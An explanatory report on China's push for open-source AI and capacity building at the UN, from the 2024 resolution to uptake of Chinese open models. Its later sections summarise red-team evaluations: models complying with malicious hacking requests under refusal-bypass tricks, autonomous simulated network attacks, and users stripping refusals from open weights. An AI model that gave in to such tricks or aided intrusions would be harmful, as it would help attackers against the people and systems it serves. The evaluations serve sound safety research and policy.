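# China's promotion of open-source AI and capacity building at the United Nations

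## What China proposed and what the General Assembly adopted

Since October 2023 the Chinese government has argued at the United Nations that countries should share artificial intelligence (AI) under open-source terms, and that richer countries should help poorer ones learn to build, use and regulate it. China has set out this position in several of its own initiatives and action plans. It also led one resolution on the subject, adopted on 1 July 2024 by the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat. The resolution contains much of what China sought on help for developing countries, but it is considerably more cautious about open source than the document China started from.

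Diplomats use the term "open source" loosely. An AI model consists largely of numerical parameters, or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on data. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its weights. Open-source AI in the strict sense also requires the developer to release code and documentation under a free licence. China's 2023 and 2025 documents and the UN resolutions do not define "open source", and the term plausibly covers open-weight models in all of them.

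Capacity building is the UN's term for helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions to develop, use and govern a technology. Here it is meant to narrow the "AI divide", the gap between and within countries in the ability to build AI and benefit from it. That gap starts with internet access. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted in July 2026 that a third of humanity is still offline (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). China addresses its proposals mainly to the "Global South", the developing countries as a political group.

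A General Assembly resolution of this kind is not binding, because the UN Charter only allows the Assembly to make recommendations. Adoption without a vote means only that no state insisted on one. Chinese officials have called the adoption "unanimous", which implies stronger support. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, points out that an earlier AI resolution set goals and principles but no rules and no process for drafting a treaty. The same is true of the China-led resolution, which Bloomberg (2024) called "largely symbolic". Governments still bargain over the wording of such resolutions, partly because drafters of later texts tend to copy it, as happened here within four months.

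### From the 2023 Initiative to the resolution

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun (2023), asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text as a General Assembly document. The UN issued it a week later as A/78/565. Circulation gives a text a UN document number and an audience, but does not mean that any other state has agreed to it.

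The 2023 Initiative is short but covers a wide range of subjects, including military restraint, personal data, ethics and bias. Its central claim about development is that all countries have an equal right to build and use AI, regardless of size, power or political system. China opposed both "exclusive groups" that obstruct others and disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is standard Chinese diplomatic language for sanctions and export controls, and the United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China for a year. China also called for assistance to developing countries and supported discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

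The United States got a resolution on AI through the Assembly before China did. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, which had circulated in draft as the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024). The resolution, the Assembly's first on AI, concerned "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems for sustainable development. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that American diplomats had sought China's support since December and had taken comments from 120 countries. A US official quoted in *United Nations adopts US-led resolution* said the drafters had accepted most of the edits suggested by Russia, China and Cuba. China became one of the 123 co-sponsors.

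In May, China's mission to the UN announced a resolution of its own. The Business Standard's *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good* quoted the mission's spokeswoman as saying that the rapid development of AI had "not fully benefited the vast majority of developing countries". Twenty-eight states submitted the draft, A/78/L.86, to the General Assembly on 25 June. They included Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Egypt and Zambia, but no member of the European Union or the G7.

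Six days later the Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). By then it had more than 140 sponsors, including the United States. According to the United Nations' *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, the Assembly adopted four resolutions without a vote that day, and the other three proclaimed days for fair play, the Kiswahili language and conjoined twins.

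### The Group of Friends and China's later plans

China moved quickly to build on the resolution. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, its foreign minister, Wang Yi (2024), presented an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All to a high-level UN meeting that China and Zambia hosted in late September 2024. The plan is a list of Chinese offers rather than a negotiated text. Its ten actions fall under five headings, which range from digital infrastructure and training to data and safety testing. Most of the offers are open-ended ("China is ready to work with other countries"), but one promises ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025.

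In the same speech, Wang proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal set of member states that support a cause. It is not based on a treaty and cannot commit the UN to anything, but it gives its chairs a regular platform and a say over the agenda. The group first met on 3 December 2024 (United Nations, *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation*, 2024), with China and Zambia as co-chairs. Representatives of more than 80 other countries attended, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*, including Brazil, Ethiopia and Russia as well as the United States, Britain and France.

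That figure counts attendance rather than membership, and an American diplomat's presence does not show that the United States supports the group. A later meeting on 5 May 2026 drew more than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and international organisations, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). This was a thematic session, so the lower number does not necessarily mean that interest has fallen. At that meeting, Chen Jiachang, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, said that China remained committed to an "open-source and open path" for AI innovation.

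The next two documents came from the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The organisers published the thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 26 July 2025. In point 11, China tied the plan closely to the UN, which it called "the main channel", and backed the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. In point 12, it urged leading AI countries to offer joint laboratories, infrastructure, training and shared datasets.

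On 17 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and other government departments issued a further plan for international cooperation. According to the Shanghai government's summary, *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the plan covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open-source development and digital talent. That month China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body outside the UN.

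### How the wording on open source changed

Set side by side, the passages on open source in these documents differ more than their similar titles would suggest.

| Text | Passage on open source | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative (China) | Call to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms" | None in the passage itself |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 (US-led) | Research and cooperation on the role of "digital solutions such as open-source artificial intelligence systems" | "potential benefits and risks" |
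| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 (China-led) | "positive benefits of open-source software, open models and open data"; states to consider benefits and risks when scaling up | "as well as the potential risks"; "among other methods and business models" |
| Capacity-Building Action Plan, September 2024 (China) | Offer to build "open-source and inclusive AI communities" | "in a responsible manner" |
| 2025 Action Plan (China) | Cross-border open-source communities and platforms; sharing of technical documentation | Compliance system; safety guidelines; "non-sensitive technology resources" |
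| July 2026 plan (China) | International open-source communities and a global open-source ecosystem | "secure, and well-governed" |

In the 2023 sentence on open source, China called for AI technology to be put in public hands. Elsewhere in the same document, it addressed risk by calling for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and for joint work against misuse by terrorists and criminal groups. It did not connect these measures to the sentence on open source or explain how a developer would trace a model that anyone may copy.

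The 2024 resolution omits this call. Its preamble notes benefits and risks together, and paragraph 7, the only operative paragraph that mentions open-source AI, encourages states "to consider the benefits and risks" when they scale up digital solutions of this type. A government can do this and still decide to keep its models closed. The phrase "among other methods and business models", which appears in both the preamble and paragraph 7, also puts companies that sell access to closed models on the same footing as those that give their weights away.

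There is some reason to suspect that other governments, particularly the United States, made China weaken the passage. Paragraph 7 closely follows the American text of March, including the phrase "scaling up" of "digital solutions such as open-source" AI. A spokesperson for the US mission, quoted in AppleMagazine's *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* (2024), said that negotiators had shaped the Chinese text to "further the vision and approach" of the American one. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role" throughout.

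None of this is proof, however. The draft of 25 June already contained both open-source passages word for word as the Assembly adopted them, so any bargaining over them took place earlier, and the draft does not show what China first proposed. China may have used the March wording from the start, as the easiest way to a consensus. The March resolution included so many Chinese, Russian and Cuban edits that its reference to open source may not even have been an American idea. The July text is also slightly more favorable to open source than the March one. In March the Assembly encouraged research into benefits and risks, while in July it noted "positive benefits" outright and added open models and open data to the list.

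The 2025 Action Plan is the more telling comparison, because China published it at its own conference and did not need American consent. Even so, its passage on open source, Point 5, is more conditional than the one from 2023. It adds practical detail on cross-border communities, "secure, reliable" platforms, and compatibility between products at different stages of the supply chain. But it also calls for an open-source compliance system and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, and it limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. The plan does not specify who decides what is sensitive, or by what test.

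Point 5 does not mention model weights either. The resources it names for sharing are technical documentation and API documentation, which tells outside programmers how to connect their software to a model. A company can publish both and keep the model on its own servers. The 2023 sentence would be a stronger basis than the 2025 paragraph for holding China to an open release of its best models.

*Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) treats this looseness as a strategy. The researchers collected 794 documents of speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025, and coded passages by theme. AI accounted for just under 4% of the coded segments. When it overlapped with another theme, that theme was development in 40% of cases, governance in 29%, security in 13%, and criticism of the West in under 2%. They conclude that China makes "deliberate use of normative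 ambiguity", stating principles broad enough to suit any political system and saying little about surveillance or enforcement.

The counts support the claim that China presents AI at the UN mainly as a matter of development. They are weaker evidence of intent, since any government that wants 193 states to agree with it would probably use vague wording too. The coding scheme had no category for open source, so the study cannot show how often Chinese diplomats raise the subject.

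### The rest of the 2024 bargain

Most of resolution 78/311 concerns what richer countries might do for poorer ones, and only a small part concerns open source. China secured much of the language it wanted on help for poorer countries. The Assembly noted "with concern" that AI divides continue to widen. It encouraged developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", to increase training, technical assistance, research cooperation, joint laboratories and technology transfers. China describes itself as one of these developing countries, so it appears in the resolution as a donor while keeping its standing as a developing country.

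The resolution limits technology transfer to "mutually agreed terms", an established UN formula meaning that the owner of a technology must consent and may set a price. The preamble pairs equal opportunities in AI with respect for intellectual property rights. The resolution specifies no sum of money and creates no fund, and the cooperation frameworks it mentions are voluntary. The American text of March already contained the same formula on technology transfer and a similar clause on intellectual property, which helps to explain why the United States could co-sponsor the Chinese one.

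The 2023 Initiative refers to the "rights and interests of humanity" but never uses the phrase "human rights". The 2024 resolution uses the phrase repeatedly. It says AI systems should be "in full respect, promotion and protection of human rights", and paragraph 3 emphasises that states must respect human rights and fundamental freedoms. The 2025 Action Plan again omits the phrase. This suggests that China accepted the language to reach a consensus but did not adopt it as its own.

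The Assembly also left out China's 2023 complaint about sanctions, which opposed "unilateral coercive measures". The nearest equivalent is a preambular paragraph expressing concern about actions "inconsistent with international law and the Charter" that could hinder the development of AI. Even a state with export controls can agree with that if it considers them lawful. In paragraph 6 the Assembly also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Fu used this line against the United States on the day of adoption. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, Fu told reporters that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment.

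The resolution excludes military AI, as the March resolution did. States probably would not have agreed on anything else otherwise, though Fu said that China regarded military AI as very important and would support a separate resolution on it.

China got less on institutions than it had asked for in 2023. Fu said that one purpose of the resolution was to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI. Paragraph 12 instead supports "a central and coordinating role" for the UN in "international development cooperation", which is a much older and less contested function. The resolution does not mention the international institution to govern AI that China had wanted states to discuss.

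### What followed from the resolution

The most specific task in the text is in paragraph 15, which asks the Secretary-General to report to the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, on the "unique challenges" that developing countries face in AI capacity building. The report was to include recommendations and be prepared "within existing resources", meaning without new money.

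Two United Nations reports from July 2025 cover related topics but respond to different resolutions. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025) responds to the Pact for the Future, which world leaders agreed in September 2024. *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (United Nations, 2025) responds to a 2023 resolution. It includes a passage, drawn from the UN's trade and development body, that is friendlier to openness than anything in the 2024 resolution. According to the passage, open-data and open-source approaches "can democratize knowledge and resources" and so foster inclusive innovation. The passage does not mention accompanying risks.

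By July 2026 the UN's work on capacity building had moved on to setting up institutions. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported global network on AI capacity building, Global Issues reported, and Guterres was about to present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI.

American support had largely gone by then. In February 2026, less than two years after co-sponsoring China's resolution, the United States voted against approving the 40 members of the Assembly's scientific panel on AI. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against. An American diplomat told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

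## The case for open-source AI as fair access to development

At the UN, Chinese officials defend open-source AI mainly on grounds of fairness between rich and poor countries. In his September 2024 speech, Foreign Minister Wang called AI "a common asset of humanity" and said that all countries should have equal rights, opportunities and rules.

Chinese officials argue that a few countries and companies limit fair access to AI. In December 2024 Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council that AI was not a pie for a small group to divide, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). He objected to "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", presumably including American export controls. Closed models raise a similar concern, because the company that runs one sets the price and decides which countries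 to serve. According to this argument, the AI divide will widen if this continues. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) warned of a "new historical injustice in AI".

China proposes open models as at least part of the remedy. Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, urged the Group of Friends to "promote open-source and accessible AI technologies" and said AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy".

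The speakers said little about how a free model helps a poor country, but people who work with the technology are more specific. *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* (Njaaga, 2026) quotes Lawrence Nderu, a computing researcher at a Kenyan university, who said open-weight models let African teams run systems on local machines, protect sensitive data and retrain the models on their own data. He wants African institutions to treat Chinese models as "scaffolding" while they build datasets, tests in African languages and eventually their own systems. The article appeared in a Kenyan newspaper but drew partly on China Daily.

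People with no connection to China make the same argument. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #67 Open-source AI as a Catalyst for Africa’s Digital Economy* reports that a panel agreed open-source AI gives young African entrepreneurs free access to tools they could not otherwise afford. One panellist, who worked for Meta, the American company behind the open-weight Llama models, gave a service for farmers and another for maternal care as examples. The equity argument therefore supports open models in general, including American ones.

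The fair-access argument is also incomplete, because a right to develop AI does not in itself oblige anyone to publish weights. Subsidised access to closed models might serve some countries just as well. Open weights do not get around export controls on chips either, since a country that cannot buy the chips cannot run a large model at home, whoever made it.

Zambia, China's co-chair in the Group of Friends, has emphasized gaps in computing power, data and financing (Zhang, 2026, *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI*). "Capacity building is not a transfer, it is a partnership," said its ambassador, Chola Milambo. None of his quoted remarks concerned open source.

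### A health ministry's choice

A health ministry that wants an AI assistant to answer nurses' questions in a local language can pay a company for access to a closed model or download an open one.

With the closed model, the ministry needs almost no equipment, and the company runs, repairs and updates the model. But the ministry pays for every answer, usually sends its questions to servers abroad, and can adapt the model only as far as the company allows.

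AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. *WAIC highlights China's practical AI solutions, growing role in Global South cooperation* (Feng and Zhang, 2026) compares two prices for a million tokens of output: $15 for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. An assistant that gives 10 million answers a year of 500 tokens each produces 5 billion tokens, which would cost $75,000 with Kimi K3 and $250,000 with Claude Fable 5, before any charge for the questions. The $15 is Moonshot's price for running Kimi K3 on its own service, so a ministry that pays it saves money but still sends its data to another company.

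To keep the data at home, the ministry has to run the model itself, which requires enough memory to hold the model's parameters. Engineers often compress each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. The memory needed, in bytes, is then half the number of parameters.

| Model | Memory for weights at 4 bits | Minimum hardware for the weights |
|---|---|---|
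| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | A laptop |
| 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | Seven 80 GB accelerators |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 1,400 GB | Eighteen 80 GB accelerators |

Accelerators are the specialised chips that run AI models. The table understates the need, because the system also uses memory for the text it is processing, and the amount grows with the number of nurses using it at once. The ministry would also have to pay for a reliable power supply, cooling, spare equipment and engineers. With either model, it would need clinicians to check the answers in the local language.

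Running a small model on a laptop is the more realistic option for many users. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of downloads. But small models generally contain less knowledge and make more mistakes, which matters a good deal in a clinic. The open models that may rival the best American systems are different from the ones that can run on cheap hardware, though advocates of open source often claim both advantages for open models.

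### What China has delivered

Most of the evidence of what China has delivered comes from its own government and consists mainly of counts of activities. Wang promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. That May, Fu (2025) reported in *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that two seminars had drawn over 180 participants from more than 40 countries, or about four to five people per country. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that officials from Indonesia, Egypt, Zambia and Brazil attended another workshop in Shanghai that October.

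In May 2026 Fu said the Group of Friends had held three workshops in China and four open meetings, involving nearly 200 representatives in total. These figures may leave out courses that Chinese ministries ran separately, so they do not show that China missed its target of ten. Fu did not say whether China had met the target.

In July 2026, Xi made a much larger pledge of 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Neither he nor Fu reported any progress on the joint laboratories proposed in the 2025 Action Plan.

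The most tangible project is MAZU, a weather-warning system that combines satellite data, radar and AI forecasting. In April 2026 the head of China's weather agency told reporters that more than 40 national weather agencies used MAZU's cloud service, and that nearly 1,000 people from over 100 developing countries and regions had trained in China on early-warning technology since 2024 (Meteorological Technology International). Three months later Xi promised to "enable 30 countries" to use MAZU. He probably meant the versions that China builds for individual countries, such as Pakistan and Ethiopia, since more than 30 agencies were already using the cloud service.

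China donated the first version of one of these to Djibouti in July 2025, and it went into operation that December, according to the China Meteorological Administration's *MAZU-Djibouti 2.0 delivered to the Republic of Djibouti*. Feng and Zhang reported that the upgrade China handed over in July 2026 should sharpen forecast resolution from nine kilometres to three, but it was not due to start operating until later that year.

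None of these accounts measures whether warnings reach people sooner or save lives. Any improvement in Djibouti would be hard to credit to MAZU alone, because two UN agencies have been running a separate $3.6 million early-warning project there since 2024, according to WMO's *From Forecasts to Early Action* (2026). MAZU is also weak evidence for open source, because the published descriptions cover a cloud service and donated equipment but do not mention weights that a weather agency could download and modify.

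The National Development and Reform Commission released a collection of ten case studies in July 2026, the Shanghai government reported. The projects span more than 20 countries and range from farming to energy, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *Case collection released in Shanghai highlights AI-based global cooperation for mutual benefit* (2026). A state information service produced the collection under the commission's guidance to showcase China's work. The collection shows that such projects exist but gives little evidence of how typical they are.

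China helped create the UN-supported network of capacity-building centres, which opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with nearly 30 centres and organisations from 19 countries. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance says in *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026) that it developed the network with institutions from Senegal, India and elsewhere and led much of the preparatory work. The network is too new to have results. Mehdi Snene, a UN adviser on digital technology, sensibly wrote in *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact* (2026) that it must produce measurable projects and "not exist merely for the sake of networking".

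### Who uses Chinese open models

The independent evidence is much better on the spread of Chinese models, which companies have driven more than diplomats have. By March 2026 users had downloaded Chinese open models 1.15 billion times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, compared with 723 million times for American ones. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Lambert and Brand date the Chinese lead to the summer of 2025. CGTN (2026) cited a lower Chinese share from Hugging Face itself, 41% of language-model downloads over a year, perhaps because the company counted a wider range of models.

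Downloads measure use only roughly, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and a company that downloads a model once may serve millions of people with it. More importantly for the equity argument, Lambert and Brand sort downloads by the country of the model's maker, so their totals do not show how many came from Kenya or Indonesia.

Some of the growth comes from China itself. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the AI models that researchers had used. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of those with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, after adjusting for other differences between papers. Among papers with no visible link to China, 9.2% used a Chinese open-weight model and 18.5% used another open-weight model. Scientists are not typical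 users, but these figures are a reason not to treat download totals as a measure of demand from the Global South.

Two studies break usage down by country, and both found that Chinese models had done best in developing countries or those close to China. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) used website traffic from 135 countries. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese share of visits rose from 3% to 13% in two months, and it passed 20% in 11 countries. By August 2025 the Chinese share worldwide had fallen to at most about 7%, as American models had about 93% of visits.

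Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and estimated that its use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Microsoft sells competing products, but these findings are favorable to DeepSeek. The report attributed DeepSeek's success partly to promotion by Chinese firms such as Huawei, and partly to its free chatbot, which doesn't require a credit card.

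That chatbot complicates the case for open source because visitors to DeepSeek's website are using a free service on the company's own computers, which DeepSeek could offer even if the weights were secret. Neither study shows how many people in developing countries run or modify the models themselves. But Human Progress' *China's AI Is Surging Across Africa* quotes the New York Times as saying that thousands of African developers had turned to Chinese models in the past year to build products such as legal services in Kenya and teaching tools in Nigeria.

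Meanwhile, the overall gap in AI use between the Global North and South has grown. Microsoft estimated that 22.9% of working-age people in the North used generative AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 13.1% in the South. By the first quarter of 2026 the figures were 27.5% and 15.4%, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), so the gap had widened from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points. It might have widened further without free Chinese models, but their spread has not been enough to close it.

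### Computing power, influence and dependence

Misuse aside, the most practical objection is that model weights are of little use without computers, electricity and skills. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African data-science platform. Only 1% had suitable chips on site, and 4% paid for cloud access to them. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or restricted free services. Barely half the population of Sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and countries there average 87 blackouts a year.

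Supporters of open source can reply that small models run on those laptops, and that adapting a model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. This is a fair reply for a start-up with a narrow task, but less convincing for a national health service. Chinese officials largely accept that open models are not enough on their own, since Fu paired open source with cooperation on computing power, data and talent. María Fernanda Espinosa, a former president of the General Assembly, praised China's open models for lowering the barrier to AI, but added that countries also need affordable computing, skilled people and public bodies able to assess AI systems (China Daily's *联大前主席：中国降低人工智能门槛利好发展中国家* (2026)). Whether anyone will pay for all this remains in dispute.

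American analysts tend to be more concerned about what China gains. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, described a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which then attract more users. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer called the popularity of Chinese open models a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", where "stack" means the models together with the hardware and services around them. China also has a defensive motive. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that openness reduces China's dependence on foreign-controlled technology.

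All this is probably right, but self-interest does not make the models less useful to a Kenyan developer. Meta also had commercial reasons for promoting Llama in Africa. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends that the United States support open models of its own, which would give developing countries more choice. The worry about influence applies more strongly to the cloud services, equipment and training that China offers alongside the models. A ministry can replace a downloaded model fairly easily, but it would find it harder to leave a Chinese cloud service after Chinese firms had installed the equipment and trained the staff.

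Chinese open models can also spread censorship. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", and when journalists tried DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, it declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Such censorship can be built into a model's weights and remain when the model is used abroad. It would seldom affect a nurse's question about dosage, but could easily affect a history lesson. Because the weights are open, users can retrain the model to remove the censorship. The American company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek R1 within weeks and published the result. But retraining takes money and skill, and users have to notice the bias first.

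Dependence is harder to fix. Brookings points out that developers alone decide what to share, and that OpenAI and the French company Mistral both became less open over time. Chinese companies could do the same, whether because Beijing restricts access or because releasing free models is unprofitable. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the long-term viability of the companies' business strategies uncertain. Downloaded copies would still work but would fall behind newer models. A country that had used a model to train its own engineers and build its own datasets, as Nderu proposes, would lose much less than one that had only run it.

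## The case that open release makes misuse harder to stop

Open weights are useful to health ministries and criminals for the same reasons. Both can run the model without the developer's permission, keep their questions private and change how the model behaves. Critics of open release argue that this makes misuse, especially hacking, much harder to stop.

They argue that while a model stays on a company's own servers, the company can watch for suspicious requests, block them, ban the people who send them, and improve its safeguards when someone finds a way round them. If all that fails, it can withdraw the model. Once the company publishes the weights, it loses these options for good. It cannot see who is running a copy or cut them off, and it cannot recall copies that other people have stored and passed on.

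Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard remains in the weights after release. But people who hold the weights can often undo that training easily. Each improvement in open models is therefore also available to criminals and hostile states. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, accepts this reasoning for models with dangerous abilities. In its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI called the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

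The need for expensive hardware limits the danger somewhat, just as it limits the benefits. Few petty criminals own the accelerators needed to run a model the size of Kimi K3, though they can rent them, and a hostile state would have no trouble getting them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. It tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each had five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. AISI also tested both models on simulated company networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

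AISI then paired each open model with a closed model that had performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated network, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months, so open models have been catching up.

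The range slightly understates how far V4-Pro lags, since on the network it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking in its time. AISI also regards the network results as weaker evidence, because it has only a few such networks. The estimate is also a poor guide to the next gap. Applied mechanically, it would have meant open models matching the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, between August and November. AISI said that its results could not predict this, because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps it had observed.

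Measures of general ability show similar gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lag by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

American government testers have reached broadly the same conclusion about hacking. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. ExploitBench scores how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The average for the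 American models comes from Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

| Model | ExploitBench score | Average step reached on "The Last Ones" (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32% | 17 |
| Leading US models (closed), average | 76% | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone gave it initial access and told it to. Real networks are usually harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route for the attack built in by its designers. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The leading American models did so on an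 average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

CAISI has also tested how readily Chinese models help with harmful requests. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 did much better, refusing most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests even when testers used the most effective of 30 such tricks. But the model never refused on ten tasks that asked it to write a working exploit without stating a malicious purpose.

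GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, so the result does not show that the answers were correct or would help anyone build a weapon. Because users can remove an open model's refusals, its refusal rate gives only a minimum estimate of how easy misuse is.

These tests show that open models can do more than they could a year earlier and that their built-in safeguards are weak. None of the tests counts actual attacks, so they do not show how many criminals have used the models or what damage followed.

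### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

Moonshot tried to reduce the danger before it published its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. During training, it found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

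Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version Moonshot released solved 81.0%. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot published the new model's weights on 4 November 2026.

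The filtering roughly doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeds 81% of the time. The improvement from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, in about three months, was five times as large as the drop caused by filtering. Moonshot's tasks are evidently easier than ExploitBench's, since Kimi K3 ran its own code on a third of them but on none of ExploitBench's 41. So the 81% does not mean that K3.1 Pro has overtaken the American models in the table.

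Still, the experiment is useful, because few developers publish results with and without a safeguard. It suggests that a filtered model can still do other work well, since K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Filtering should also be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because the model never learned the material. Someone with enough data and computing power could presumably teach it that material, but Moonshot's figures do not show how difficult that would be.

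### No single Western position

Western governments do not agree on what to do about this, and Western companies publish weights too. The European Union has come closest to a settled rule. Its AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS*). To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let people use and modify the model for free. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful ones, must meet all the requirements whatever the licence, and have faced possible fines since August 2026.

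The Act does not forbid publishing the weights of such a model, but it requires the developer to assess and reduce serious risks. This is useful before release. After release, a regulator can fine the company, but copies of the model will still be in circulation.

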